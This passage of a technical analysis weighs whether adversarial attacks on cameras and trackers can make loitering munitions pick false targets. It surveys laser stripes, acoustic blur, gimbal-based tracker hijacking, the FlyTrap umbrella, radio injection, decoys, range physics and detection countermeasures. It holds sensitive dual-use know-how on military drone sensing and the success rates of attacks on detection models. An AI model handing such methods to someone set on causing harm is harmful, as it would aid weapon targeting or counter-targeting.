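The number of stripes in a frame is roughly the flicker rate divided by the frame rate. The height of each stripe is roughly

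rows lit = (exposure time + flash time) / time between rows

If each row is exposed for 3 times the interval between rows and a flash lasts 7 intervals, the stripe is about 10 rows high. At dusk the camera might lengthen the exposure to 290 intervals, and the same flash would spread over nearly 300 rows as a soft glow across a large part of the picture. In bright sun the stripes are sharp, but each row collects so little light that the flash has to be very strong.

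Sayles and colleagues, who used stripes to change how a classifier labelled an object, lit the object with a flickering lamp. That works indoors with one object and a lamp the attacker controls, but nobody can light a battlefield this way. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues aimed a laser at the camera lens instead. This produced stripes in all seven CMOS cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to a smartphone, but none in a CCD camera that exposed the whole picture at once.

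To measure the effect on detectors, Köhler and colleagues recorded stripes from a surveillance camera in a dark enclosure and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million disturbed frames. They ran two detectors on the frames, Faster R-CNN and SSD (a faster single-pass design), and counted the objects that vanished, moved or appeared.

The stripes mainly hid objects. With the longest flashes and exposures tested, they hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. Longer flashes hid more objects but hardly changed the number of false ones, so a defender who wants false targets can't get them just by making the disturbance stronger. However, the researchers chose their settings to hide as many objects as possible, and settings chosen to create false objects might produce more of them.

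The laser has the same timing problem as radio interference, so its stripes appear at random heights in the picture. The beam must also stay on the lens of a diving munition.

### Blur from movement that never happened

Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes and shifts the lens, the sensor or the digital picture to cancel it. Accelerometers and gyroscopes are chips that contain a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

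Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, worked out which blurs would fool a detector. Each pixel in a blurred picture is the average of all the points that passed over it during the exposure:

B = (X₀ + X₁ + … + Xₙ) / (n + 1)

B is the blurred pixel, and X₀ to Xₙ are the values that passed over it. Averaging these values can erase the outline of a real car, or smear a kerb, a shadow and a patch of wall into a shape with the proportions of a car.

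Their model suggests that the method would be weaker at a munition's usual distances. A false acceleration a shifts the image of an object by

shift = f × a × T² / (2u)

where f is the focal length of the lens, T is the exposure time and u is the distance to the object. The shift is a hundred times smaller for a truck at 1 kilometre than for a car at 10 metres. A false rotation blurs near and distant objects alike, so against a munition the sound would have to work mainly through the gyroscope.

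In simulations on road scenes with five detectors, the best blur hid every object the researchers chose. It created a false object of some kind in about 70% to 98% of images, depending on the detector. It was less reliable at creating a particular kind of object, producing false cars in 58% to 91% of attempts and false trucks in only 9% to 32%.

For a physical test, Ji and colleagues fixed a phone in a moving car with a speaker about 10 centimetres away. They tried to hide, create and relabel an object in four places, and recorded a five-second clip of each attempt. On average, the blur hid the object in 98.3% of frames, created the intended kind of object in 43.7% and gave an object the intended wrong label in 43.1%. Creation rates ranged from 17% for a truck in a city street to 76% for a bus at a crossroads. Each average covers only four clips, one from each place, so it is a poor guide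 to how well the method would work elsewhere.

Still, a rate of 43.7% per frame would be useful to a defender. If frames were independent, it would pass the invented test of three detections in five frames about 38% of the time. But the researchers got that rate by photographing each scene beforehand and using the detector's labels and scores to search for a suitable blur. A defender wouldn't know what an approaching munition could see, and would have to reach its sensors from much further than 10 centimetres. In a separate test, the researchers produced a false gyroscope reading from 1.1 metres.

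Sound can also disrupt a camera without a stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) bolted a webcam to a speaker, played low-pitched sound and filmed 100 pictures on a monitor. At the most disruptive pitches, the detection rate of YOLOv11 fell by nearly 10%. The researchers suspect that the sound shook the webcam's lightweight autofocus lens.

That figure doesn't show how often the sound created objects, because the researchers defined the detection rate as the share of detections that scored at least 0.5, whether or not the objects were real. Their examples don't clearly separate created objects from relabelled ones either. Their picture of a false detection shows a traffic light labelled as a person, which is a relabelled object, while their example of a wrong label includes a stretch of road labelled as a person, which is a created object.

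Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues chose low-pitched sound because it travels further and bends around obstacles. But they ran their tests with the camera attached to the speaker, so the longer range is unconfirmed. A drone's propeller also shakes its camera throughout the flight, so its designers have probably damped the mount.

### Making a tracker change targets

Sound can also turn the whole camera. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view level. If sound makes the gyroscope register a false rotation, the gimbal turns the camera to compensate.

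In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this to make a drone's tracker switch from one object to another. Suppose a tracker predicts that its truck will be at column 600 of the picture, and another truck is at column 540. If the camera swings left and the picture shifts 60 pixels to the right, the other truck is now at column 600 and the original one is at 660. The tracker then follows the other truck because it is in the predicted place.

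In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five trackers, the tracker switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. Physical tests on a commercial drone, some in flight, had an overall success rate of 95.5%.

The false target in these tests was a real object of the same kind, usually 1 to 3 metres from the original. A defender could provide one by parking a decoy beside each vehicle. But if the tracker switched to the decoy, the munition would still land very close to the vehicle.

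The method also requires access that a defender won't have. Li and colleagues studied the responses of an identical gimbal in advance, attached a small vibrating device to the drone, and tracked the drone and both objects throughout the attack. They suggest that somebody posing as a maintenance technician could fit the device, but a defender couldn't do this to an incoming munition. They also mention long-range sound emitters and lasers as ways to shake the gimbal remotely. Some munitions have gimbals, including the long-range attack drone whose camera Hackaday described, but the method doesn't affect a camera fixed to the airframe.

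### FlyTrap's umbrella

FlyTrap is a printed pattern that makes a drone fly too close to the person it is following. Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, developed it and presented their paper, *FlyTrap* (2025), at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026. They printed the pattern on an umbrella, because an umbrella is large, fairly flat and easy to point at a drone.

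The drones in the study follow one person at a steady distance. The tracker saves a picture of the person at the start and looks for the best match in each new frame. The flight software then keeps the tracker's box in the centre of the frame and at its original size. If the box shrinks, the software treats this as the person moving away, and the drone flies closer.

When the person opens the umbrella, the tracker's box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern. The drone advances until that part looks as large as the whole person did before:

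new distance = starting distance × (size of the part in the box / size of the person)

If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the part in the box is 0.3 metres tall and the drone starts 12 metres away, it stops at about 2.1 metres. A more elaborate pattern contains finer and finer detail. As the drone approaches, its camera resolves more of this detail, so the box shrinks again and the drone keeps coming.

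The researchers first tested patterns made for four trackers whose workings they knew. For safety, they carried the drone by hand, walking it forward from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres until the box returned to its original size. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres in every run, but some runs started closer than that. Collisions, defined as a final distance of half a metre or less, are more telling. The two patterns with finer detail produced a collision in every run, while the simpler ones never did.

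They then flew three consumer drones whose software they didn't know, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 metres | Within 6 metres | Within 0.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

A net gun can catch a drone nine metres away, and the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro this way. There were only ten flights per drone, so the success rates are rough. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

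Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, a simple version whose pattern looked like a standing person. In digital tests, simple patterns also transferred better to trackers they weren't made for, with an average score of 13.1% against 4.0% for more detailed ones. This fits the earlier finding that realistic false pictures should transfer better than patterns tuned to one network.

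FlyTrap shows that a passive object can mislead a tracker that has no detector, and a munition in the operator-selected mode may use a tracker of this kind. But FlyTrap is designed to draw the tracker closer, which is the opposite of what a defender needs. A munition is already trying to reach its target, and the shrunken box is still on the person holding the umbrella. At most, the smaller box might mislead a munition that uses the target's apparent size to judge its distance.

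None of the three drones was built as a weapon. Military.com's article *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (March 2026) reports that DJI declined to discuss the possible uses of the research, and quotes the company as saying that its products "are not intended for military purposes". The distances are also short. Xie and his co-authors designed the patterns for drones within 20 metres, and recordings from a 4K phone camera suggest that they might work at 30 or 40 metres, but a munition that close is about to hit.

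### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy creates a false detection without transmitting a signal. A dummy tank reflects ordinary light into the lens, so it appears in every frame, in the right perspective, to every munition that flies past. It also stays in one place on the ground, so its track matches that of a parked vehicle. No electronic method has achieved all of this at once.

A decoy also lets the defender control where the munition dives. Electronic interference might create a false target over a house, whereas the defender can put a dummy tank in an empty field. This removes much of the danger to bystanders described earlier, if the defender keeps people away from the dummy.

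Decoys work best on a munition that is still searching. The digital FlyTrap tests also included an umbrella printed with a photograph of a person. On average it scored 36.0% when the photograph matched the person and place in the video, and 12.6% when it matched neither. A tracker that has locked onto a particular truck would probably ignore a dummy that looks like a different truck, at least until it lost its target.

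Reports from 2026 mention mannequins and "zebra" camouflage as measures against drones. A mannequin has the outline of a person, so it can create a false detection, as the false people that GhostShot inserted into CCD cameras did. Stripes break up an outline, so they should be more likely to cause a missed detection, which may save a striped truck but leaves the munition armed.

These reports of use show that people thought the measures worth trying, but they don't give the number of munitions that dived on a mannequin or missed a striped vehicle. Even a destroyed mannequin would be weak evidence that the software was fooled, because a human operator may have chosen the target. To show an effect on the software, somebody would have to recover the munition's video with the detector's bounding boxes on it, or know that the munition had no operator.

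CSIS, whose study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports the opposing claim that recognition software can tell decoys from real targets. That could be true of some decoys at some distances. Software might detect at 300 metres that a dummy has no gaps between its wheels, but at 1 kilometre a vehicle may be only 8 pixels wide, too few to show such gaps. A munition that commits to a target at 1 kilometre and never checks again could hit a dummy that the same software would reject at closer range.

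Designers who have collected pictures of a dummy can also train the software to recognize "decoy" as a separate class. Maurin hypothesizes that even a decoy the software rejects may be of some use, because the enemy's software or analysts have to spend time on it.

The evidence for an effect on people is better. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The call worked on people, who can be curious or worried, so it is little evidence of how a neural network would respond to deception.

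Decoys have also worked on a large scale against air defences. Russia sends unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, among its armed ones. According to media reports cited by Maurin, they make up half of the swarms sent against Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. These drones fool radar with a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar signals strongly enough to make a small drone look like a larger one, but the lens wouldn't fool a camera.

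Maurin judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more to attack it than the defender spent to make it, and by whether it gives the defender freedom to act. An elaborate dummy tank could easily cost more than the cheap loitering munition that attacks it. A mannequin in old clothes would probably meet the cost test if the munition searches for people. Either decoy might be worth the money if it drew a munition away while real vehicles crossed open ground.

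Watching how a captured munition steers would work better for testing decoys than for testing electronic patterns. The defender only needs to know whether a munition running that version of the software steers toward a dummy, and the test requires no interference equipment.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the distances researchers tested, which aren't necessarily the limits of each method. There is no measured distance for decoys.

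| Method | Line of sight | Knowledge needed | Tested distance | Evidence on drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio injection | Not needed, but the casing and angle change the effect | Little to disrupt the picture; exact timing and a practice device to control it | Up to 30 centimetres for GlitchHiker | Disrupted drone cameras; no control of what the picture showed |
| Projected light (*GhostImage*) | Needed, with the projector aimed at the lens | A similar camera; the classifier's workings for the best results | 1 to 5 metres | None; tests on separate cameras |
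| Flickering laser (Köhler and colleagues) | Needed, with the beam on the lens | Little to make stripes; exact timing to place them | Laboratory enclosure | None; effects on detectors simulated from recorded stripes |
| Sound against a camera (Ji and colleagues) | Not strictly needed, but obstacles weaken the sound | The camera model, the scene and the detector's outputs | About 10 centimetres for false objects; 1.1 metres for a false sensor reading | None; tests on a phone in a car |
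| Sound against a gimbal (Li and colleagues) | Not needed with a device on the drone | An identical gimbal and the positions of the drone and both objects | Device attached to the drone in the main design | Tracker switched between real objects or lost its target, including in flight |
| Printed pattern (Xie and colleagues) | Needed, with the pattern facing the camera | The tracker's workings for the best results; one pattern worked without them | Flights starting at about 2 and 12 metres | Three consumer drones flew too close in 30% to 80% of flights, depending on the drone and the distance counted as success; no collisions with the Mini 4 Pro |
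| Decoys | Needed, but no aiming | What the munition searches for and how it looks from the air | No measured distance | Reports of use; no measured effect on a munition's software |

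## Range, motion and numbers

Most of the radio attacks on cameras worked from less than half a metre away. A munition may recognise a target from several hundred metres, so a defender needs about the same range to make it choose a false target before the real one. The munition is also moving, and it may arrive with a dozen others that carry different cameras.

### Power and distance

Radio waves spread out as they travel. At a distance d from the antenna they cover a sphere with an area of 4πd², so in free space the power reaching each square metre is

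power per square metre = P × G / (4πd²)

P is the transmitter's power. G is the antenna's gain, which is how strongly it radiates towards the munition compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The electric field's strength is proportional to the square root of the power per square metre, so the field halves each time the distance doubles.

The false voltage in the munition's wiring depends on that field. To keep the field constant with the same antenna, a defender has to raise the power with the square of the distance:

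new power = old power × (new distance / old distance)²

An effect that works at 5 metres therefore needs 100², or 10,000, times as much power at 500 metres.

A directional antenna can provide part of that factor by sending most of the power one way, but the defender has to aim it. If the 5-metre test used an antenna with no gain, an antenna with a gain of 100 reduces the required increase in transmitter power from 10,000 times to 100 times. An ideal beam with that gain is about 23 degrees wide, or 200 metres across at a distance of 500 metres.

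With a gain of 10,000, the transmitter needs no extra power, but the beam is only about 20 metres across at that range. A munition crossing the beam at 40 metres per second would leave it in half a second unless the antenna tracked the munition. At a given frequency, the antenna's area also has to grow in proportion to its gain, and a large antenna is hard to carry or hide.

The square rule assumes empty space. Hills and buildings block radio waves, and reflections from the ground can strengthen or weaken them. The rule also fails very close to an antenna, where the fields fall off faster than a travelling wave does. The magnetic field near a small loop falls with the cube of the distance, so holding it constant over a tenfold increase in distance takes a million times the power instead of a hundred times. A defender who uses the square rule to extrapolate from a test at a few centimetres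 may badly underestimate the power needed.

Köhler and colleagues used a standard form of the free-space equation to roughly estimate what a longer-range attack on a CCD camera would require. Their small transmitter could not distort the picture from more than 50 centimetres away. Interference was stronger at 20 centimetres than at 10 because the camera was slightly outside the antenna's beam at the shorter distance.

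### Tested distances

Jiang and colleagues found in their review that most injection attacks still needed physical access to the target or a position close to it. The range depended partly on how the energy entered the target. Attacks through the electric field between nearby conductors, which work on touchscreens, reached at most 7 centimetres, and attacks through a magnetic field reached 15 centimetres. Some radio-wave attacks worked from beyond 6 metres, but their targets were a microphone and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

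Camera tests have used shorter distances. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how to detect such interference, placed their antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from a CMOS camera. The table applies the square rule to several tests.

| Test | Greatest distance | Power needed at 500 metres, as a multiple of the test's |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CMOS camera | 20 centimetres | About 6 million |
| GlitchHiker, CMOS cameras | 30 centimetres | About 3 million |
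| Köhler and colleagues, CCD camera | 50 centimetres | 1 million |
| Lidar and microphone attacks in the review | More than 6 metres | Less than 7,000 |

These multiples are relative to different transmitters, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by difficulty. Jiang and colleagues warn that differences in equipment make it nearly impossible to compare reported distances between studies. They want researchers to state what counts as success at a claimed distance and how often the attack succeeded over repeated trials.

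Many researchers assume that a stronger amplifier and a better antenna would extend the range, and Köhler and colleagues called this straightforward. Jiang and colleagues, however, described such claims as "largely unverified".

The physics supports Köhler and colleagues' view that a strong enough field can be delivered at longer range. They tested at short range partly because their shielded box was small and they had to avoid disturbing legitimate radio users. An army has more room and more power, and might not publish what it found. But delivering a strong field at 500 metres doesn't give the defender the timing and the knowledge of the camera that the researchers had in the laboratory.

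### A munition closing at 40 metres per second

Suppose an emitter transmits at constant power, equally in all directions, and a munition flies level at 40 metres per second along a line that passes 30 metres to one side of it. In five seconds the munition covers 200 metres, from 250 metres short of the emitter to 50 metres short.

| Time | Distance to emitter | Angle between flight path and emitter | Power per square metre at the munition, relative to the start |
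|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 252 metres | 7° | 1 |
| 1 second | 212 metres | 8° | 1.4 |
| 2 seconds | 173 metres | 10° | 2.1 |
| 3 seconds | 133 metres | 13° | 3.6 |
| 4 seconds | 95 metres | 18° | 7.0 |
| 5 seconds | 58 metres | 31° | 18.6 |

Most of this helps a disrupting attack, which only has to corrupt the picture. Once the field is strong enough to cause errors, it keeps getting stronger as the munition approaches. The changing angle might briefly weaken the coupling, but the defender can allow for that with some spare power.

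A controlling attack has to put a particular voltage on the wire, but the voltage a signal adds changes as the munition approaches. In the example, the field becomes 4.3 times as strong, so a signal that added 0.2 volts at the start would add about 0.86 volts at the end, even if the angle made no difference. Grey parts of a false picture would turn white long before the added voltage got that high.

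A defender with a radar could measure the distance and turn the power down to match. The angle is harder to correct for, because its effect depends on how the wires run inside the airframe. More than half of the change in angle happens in the last second, and a real munition also rolls, pitches and shakes.

Jiang and colleagues say that this sensitivity to distance, angle and position often limits controlling attacks to stationary targets. They list moving the target as a defence against injection because movement disrupts the attacker's control of the voltage, so a munition in flight already has this protection.

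The movement affects timing less. The signal's travel time shortens by about 0.65 millionths of a second over the five seconds, which would shift a false shape by about 24 pixels in the earlier example of a 1,280-pixel-wide picture. A radar could also correct for that shift. The defender's main difficulty is still finding out when each frame begins.

### How early the effect has to start

A munition approaching its target comes within range of even a weak emitter beside that target, but usually too late to turn far enough to miss. Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. If a false target appears when the munition is 50 metres from the real one, it has 1.25 seconds left and can shift its path by about 16 metres. From 20 metres it can shift by 2.5 metres, and from 5 metres by only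 16 centimetres. An attack that works only within 5 metres therefore can't save the target, even if the false one is convincing.

The same problem limits an idea from the umbrella experiments. Xie and colleagues suggest that pulling a tracking drone closer could bring it within reach of short-range attacks on its sensors. That makes sense against a surveillance drone hovering 12 metres away, but a munition doesn't hold its position.

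A longer range also gives the attack more time to get past the munition's checks. In the invented five-frame test, with a false detection in one frame out of ten, a false target had a 64% chance of passing within 20 seconds. In five seconds there are only 30 separate windows, and the chance falls to about 23%. For a munition flying straight at the emitter at 40 metres per second, 20 seconds of exposure requires the effect to start 800 metres away. That takes 25,600 times the power needed for the same effect at 5 metres.

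### One emission, many munitions

People who call electronic attack scalable may mean that one emission affects many munitions, that many cheap emitters cover a front, or that engineers can produce new signals quickly. An attack can be scalable in one of these ways but not the others.

Zhang and colleagues list the ability to disrupt several targets at once as an advantage of electromagnetic injection. This is plausible, because a radio wave reaches everything in its path. Controlling what several munitions detect at once is much less plausible, because their sensors' frames aren't synchronised and each munition flies at a different distance and angle.

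Even disruption is less certain when the hardware differs. The best evidence on how much hardware matters comes from motion sensors. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023), Jang, Cho and colleagues found that each model of flight-control board was most vulnerable at a different frequency, and that several copies of the same model behaved almost identically.

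If cameras follow the same pattern, a wave of mass-produced munitions could share one weakness, while defenders would need several signals to fool a mixed wave. A manufacturer that changed supplier halfway through a production run might create a mixed wave unintentionally.

To affect several munitions at once, a single beam also has to cover them all. The six or so drones that approached Zaporizhzhia as a group might have fitted in a beam 200 metres across. If they had come from six directions, the jammer would have needed separate beams, or an antenna that radiates in all directions and so lacks the gain of a directional one.

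### Many emitters along a front

Spreading emitters out reduces the power each one needs. To cover a 10-kilometre front, a single emitter in the middle has to reach 5 kilometres. Ten emitters have to reach only 500 metres each, so each needs a hundredth of the power, and all ten together need a tenth. Their circles of coverage would only just touch, so a real defence would need more than ten.

The saving in total power disappears when the defender has to cover an area such as a city. With ten emitters instead of one, each covers a tenth of the area and needs about a tenth of the power, so the total stays the same. Ten small transmitters are still easier to buy, move and replace than one huge one. But their shorter range also limits how high they reach, so an emitter with a range of 50 metres can't affect a munition searching from 300 metres up.

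In *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, Watling and Sylvia (2025) argue on military grounds for spreading emitters out. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, draws on interviews with engineers and operators and their own observations in Ukraine, Israel and elsewhere. Armies used to leave electronic warfare to a few specialists with dedicated vehicles. Watling and Sylvia want roughly one software-defined radio in every platoon. Such a radio's program determines what it transmits, so the same device can carry messages, listen for the enemy or jam.

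In the paper's scheme, a platoon's sections carry separate antennas that connect to the radio. Platoon soldiers only switch functions on and off, while a small specialist team at battalion level sends them updated signals. A brigade keeps larger transmitters for distant or difficult targets and makes sure its units don't jam one another. The paper acknowledges that equipping a whole army at once would cost too much, and proposes doing it brigade by brigade.

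Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time by August 2023, a fall attributed to Russian electronic warfare. But the shell has a receiver built to pick up faint satellite signals, whereas a camera's wiring picks up radio waves only by accident.

Their case concerns radio links and navigation much more than cameras. In their example of several units defending against one drone, the first unit jams the drone's control signal, a neighbouring unit jams its satellite navigation, and another transmitter jams the receiver for its video. A munition that chooses its own target from stored images may use none of these signals.

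Watling and Sylvia discuss an attack that makes an enemy camera send its command post the same few seconds of video over and over. The camera takes instructions by radio, and the attack deceives the people watching the video. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, describe an attack that replaces the picture a drone uses to navigate. The attacker first needs backdoor access to the flight controller, for example through malicious software. Neither example is evidence that a defender could put a false tank into the picture by transmitting at the camera's wiring.

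### New signals at short notice

A software-defined radio can switch to a new signal as soon as it receives one, so the delay depends on how fast engineers can work out what to send. For radio links, this can be very fast. Watling and Sylvia describe four radios working together, one transmitting and three listening. If the enemy's radio changes frequency to escape the jamming, the listening radios detect the change and the transmitter switches to the new frequency.

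A defender can learn almost nothing from a camera's signals. Its stray emissions are too weak to study from hundreds of metres away, and a munition that steers itself may not transmit its video. The defender might see the munition turn, but couldn't tell whether it had found a false target, found a real one or reached a point on its programmed route.

Watling and Sylvia recognise a similar limit for attacks that exploit how a particular device reacts to a signal. The designer of such an attack has to know what the signal does inside the hardware, so recording transmissions across the battlefield isn't enough. They expect algorithms to speed up the study of captured equipment, so that new signals reach the front sooner.

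This part of their argument applies most directly to cameras. A team could capture a munition, find a signal that disrupts its camera's picture, and send that signal to every platoon's radio overnight, provided the radios and antennas could transmit it strongly enough. With published methods, the signal would probably disrupt the picture without making the munition detect a false target.

### Friendly equipment

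The square rule is a problem for the defender's own equipment near the antenna. If the antenna radiates equally in all directions, a friendly radio 5 metres away receives 10,000 times as much power per square metre as a munition 500 metres away. Some friendly equipment is shielded and the munition may have little shielding, but the difference in shielding would have to be large to offset a factor of 10,000.

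Ordinary jamming already causes this kind of trouble. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, another RUSI study, Watling and Bronk (2024) describe an exercise in which a counter-drone system mistook soldiers' personal radios for drones and cut off a whole squadron's communications. During an operation they observed, electronic protection against drones disabled the system that showed friendly positions across a division's front, and troops went back to paper maps.

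Interfering with cameras would also put friendly drones, vehicle sights and phones at risk. Cheap drones on both sides probably use similar commercial sensors, so a signal that disturbs the enemy's cameras could well disturb friendly ones. Watling and Sylvia report that both armies in Ukraine sometimes reduce their jamming so they can fly their own drones. A commander might switch off a camera-disturbing emitter for the same reason, which would let enemy munitions fly through without interference.

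### Emitters as targets

Watling and Bronk warn that an enemy can locate a jammer by its emissions and strike it, so defenders can't jam continuously unless several jammers take turns. Watling and Sylvia suggest placing the antenna away from the radio, the operator and the power supply, so that a strike ideally destroys only the antenna. The risk of being located and struck is one of the better arguments for using many small emitters instead of a single large one.

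Taking turns works best when the defender knows that a munition is coming. Most drones can be detected by their transmissions, but the group that approached Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing. Microphones can detect an engine and give its rough direction. Watling and Bronk say microphones are cheap and reliable for this, but generally too slow to aim a weapon. A radar can track the munition precisely, but it is another emitter for the enemy to find. Without good warning, a defender must either transmit for long periods or risk starting the interference too late.

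### High-power microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon is meant to overload or burn out a drone's electronics, so it doesn't need to create a false target. The defender doesn't have to know what the detector responds to or when a frame begins. Watling and Bronk describe a narrow, cone-shaped beam that can affect several drones at once if they fly close together.

The beam must still be strong enough at the target, and the square rule applies to it too. Watling and Bronk add that because the beam is wider than a laser's, it is harder to keep from damaging friendly and civilian electronics. They say such weapons tend to cost more to buy than comparable guns or missiles but much less per engagement. In their plan, brigades would hold directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, mainly for use against reconnaissance drones at medium altitude. Few units would therefore have one nearby when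 a munition dived.

Watling and Bronk favour smoke as a simpler defence for the unit under attack. They expect it to remain highly effective even against munitions that choose their own targets, provided the warning comes in time. Smoke blocks the view of both CMOS and CCD cameras, and some kinds also block thermal cameras. It protects only a small area for a short time, but most tanks already carry smoke launchers.

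### Drones without a sense of balance

Jang and colleagues found a way to bring down a drone with much less power than they estimated a microwave weapon would need. They attacked the wired channel that carries motion sensor readings to the flight controller, which uses them many times a second to keep the drone level.

Interference flips some of the bits on the channel. The controller then speeds up some rotors and slows or stops others to correct a tilt that never happened, and the drone tips over. In a flight test, the rotor commands went wrong within one log reading, or 0.025 seconds. In a simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground in 1.07 seconds, almost exactly the time free fall from that height would take.

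This disruptive attack avoids most of the steps that make a false detection difficult. The attacker doesn't have to control the picture or fool the detector, and the tracker doesn't matter once the drone can't fly.

The tests covered short distances. The researchers disturbed a home-built drone from up to 2.4 metres while a frame held it in place. Flight-control boards of the kind used in commercial drones took dozens of times as much power to disturb as the hobby boards, and in one test a far stronger transmitter had to be within half a metre. Because the power needed rises with the square of the distance, a board that takes 49 times as much power to disturb is vulnerable at only a seventh of the distance.

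Jang and colleagues also estimated the power needed at 100 metres by fitting a curve to antenna simulations. At long distances the curve rises with the square of the distance, as the free-space equation predicts, so it isn't independent evidence that the attack would work at that range. They did no long-range field test, which would have required government permission.

The attack is claimed to need far less power than a pulse weapon. That advantage may be real, but it is probably smaller than the comparison suggests, because pulse weapons usually deliver their power in extremely short bursts. Their peak power is therefore a poor guide to the energy or the size of generator a defender would need.

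Before transmitting, the defender would have to identify the approaching drone and look up its board in a database of vulnerable frequencies. This is easier for a popular commercial model than for a munition whose maker changes parts between batches. The flight tests also used a multirotor drone, which falls if one rotor stops. The Lancet-3 and the Molniya have fixed wings, and a munition with wings and a tail might keep gliding with its motion sensors disturbed, perhaps far enough to reach its target.

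## How munition designers can resist false detections

Distance, motion and unknown timing already protect a munition's camera, and designers can add further protection with metal or software. Extra metal makes every munition heavier and more expensive. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but most software that rejects false targets also rejects some real ones.

### Keeping the signal out

A metal casing around the camera, cable and computer reflects or absorbs much of the radio energy before it reaches the wiring, but Jiang and colleagues rate shielding as weak protection because an opponent can transmit more power. In their example, a shield weakens the signal by a factor of 10,000, and a well-equipped opponent makes up for it with 10,000 times the power.

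That objection is weaker for a munition in flight than for a camera on a laboratory bench. Under the square rule, such a shield also divides the emitter's range by 100, so an emitter that could disturb an unshielded camera from 500 metres away could disturb a shielded one only from within 5 metres. A defender who already needs about a million times the power of a laboratory test will struggle to increase it by another factor of 10,000.

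Real shields may well perform worse, because the lens needs an opening and cables have to pass through the casing. Zhang and colleagues point out in their simulation study that both can weaken a shield. Conductive paint or foil might add only a few grams, but a closed metal box would leave less weight for the battery or the warhead.

The table gives the review's ratings for shielding and its alternatives.

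| Protection | Cost | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Medium | Low | More power overcomes it |
| Filters that block unused frequencies | Medium | Low | A short stretch of unprotected wire can still pick up interference |
| Paired or twisted wires that cancel interference | High | Moderate | Fails if the two wires pick up unequal amounts |
| Circuit layout with fewer exposed tracks | High | High | Too little testing in real devices |
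| Optical fibre instead of electrical cable | High | High | Needs a redesign |

Camera cables often use paired wires already, and the GlitchHiker attack worked despite them. Replacing the cable with optical fibre would prevent interference from entering there, but it could still enter through the wires that power the sensor.

Shortening the cable may not reduce the interference it picks up. When Zhang and colleagues tried cables from 16 to 100 centimetres long in their study of injection detection, the longest one let in the least interference. How well a wire picks up a signal depends on how its length matches the signal's frequency, so a designer would have to measure each layout.

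Jiang and colleagues warn that many proposed protections lack theoretical assurance, experimental validation or real-world deployment. They count more than 70 papers on attacks since 2013, many of which end with a short list of protections that the researchers never built, and argue that these lists create a false sense of security. Their own "high" rating for circuit layout is based largely on assumptions in earlier papers. But a munition's designer doesn't need perfect protection, only enough to reduce the range of the interference until it comes too late.

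### Recognising injected signals

Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to calibrate black. The sensor exposes and reads these optically black pixels along with the rest of each row. Since they receive no light, an unusually high value in one of them must come from the electronics. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues used these pixels to detect interference without extra hardware.

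In the simplest version of their method, the software compares the value K of a black pixel with a threshold θ:

K = n + δ, and the software reports interference if K > θ

Here n is the sensor's ordinary noise and δ is the amount that interference adds. The designer sets θ high enough that ordinary noise rarely exceeds it. If N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x, interference that alters r rows escapes notice in all of them with probability

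N(θ − δ)^r

If the chance of escape is 90% in each row, the chance of escaping in every row is about 12% over 20 rows and 0.003% over 100. The formula assumes that the rows are independent, so it may overstate how well the method works.

Measuring how widely the black pixels' values spread within a frame gave the best results in tests of four CMOS sensors connected to a Raspberry Pi. The standard deviation of these values averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it.

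The table gives two measures of accuracy. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed frame has a wider spread than a randomly chosen undisturbed one. The second is the equal error rate, which is the share of disturbed frames the software misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of undisturbed frames.

| Sensor | Black columns | Chance that the disturbed frame has the wider spread | Equal error rate |
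|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 98.0% | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 99.2% | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 99.1% | 1.2% |

The check took 0.000135 seconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi. At 30 frames per second, that is about 0.4% of the computer's time, so even a very cheap munition could run it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network that made no errors in their tests. It took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, which is too slow to check every frame when a new one arrives every 0.03 seconds.

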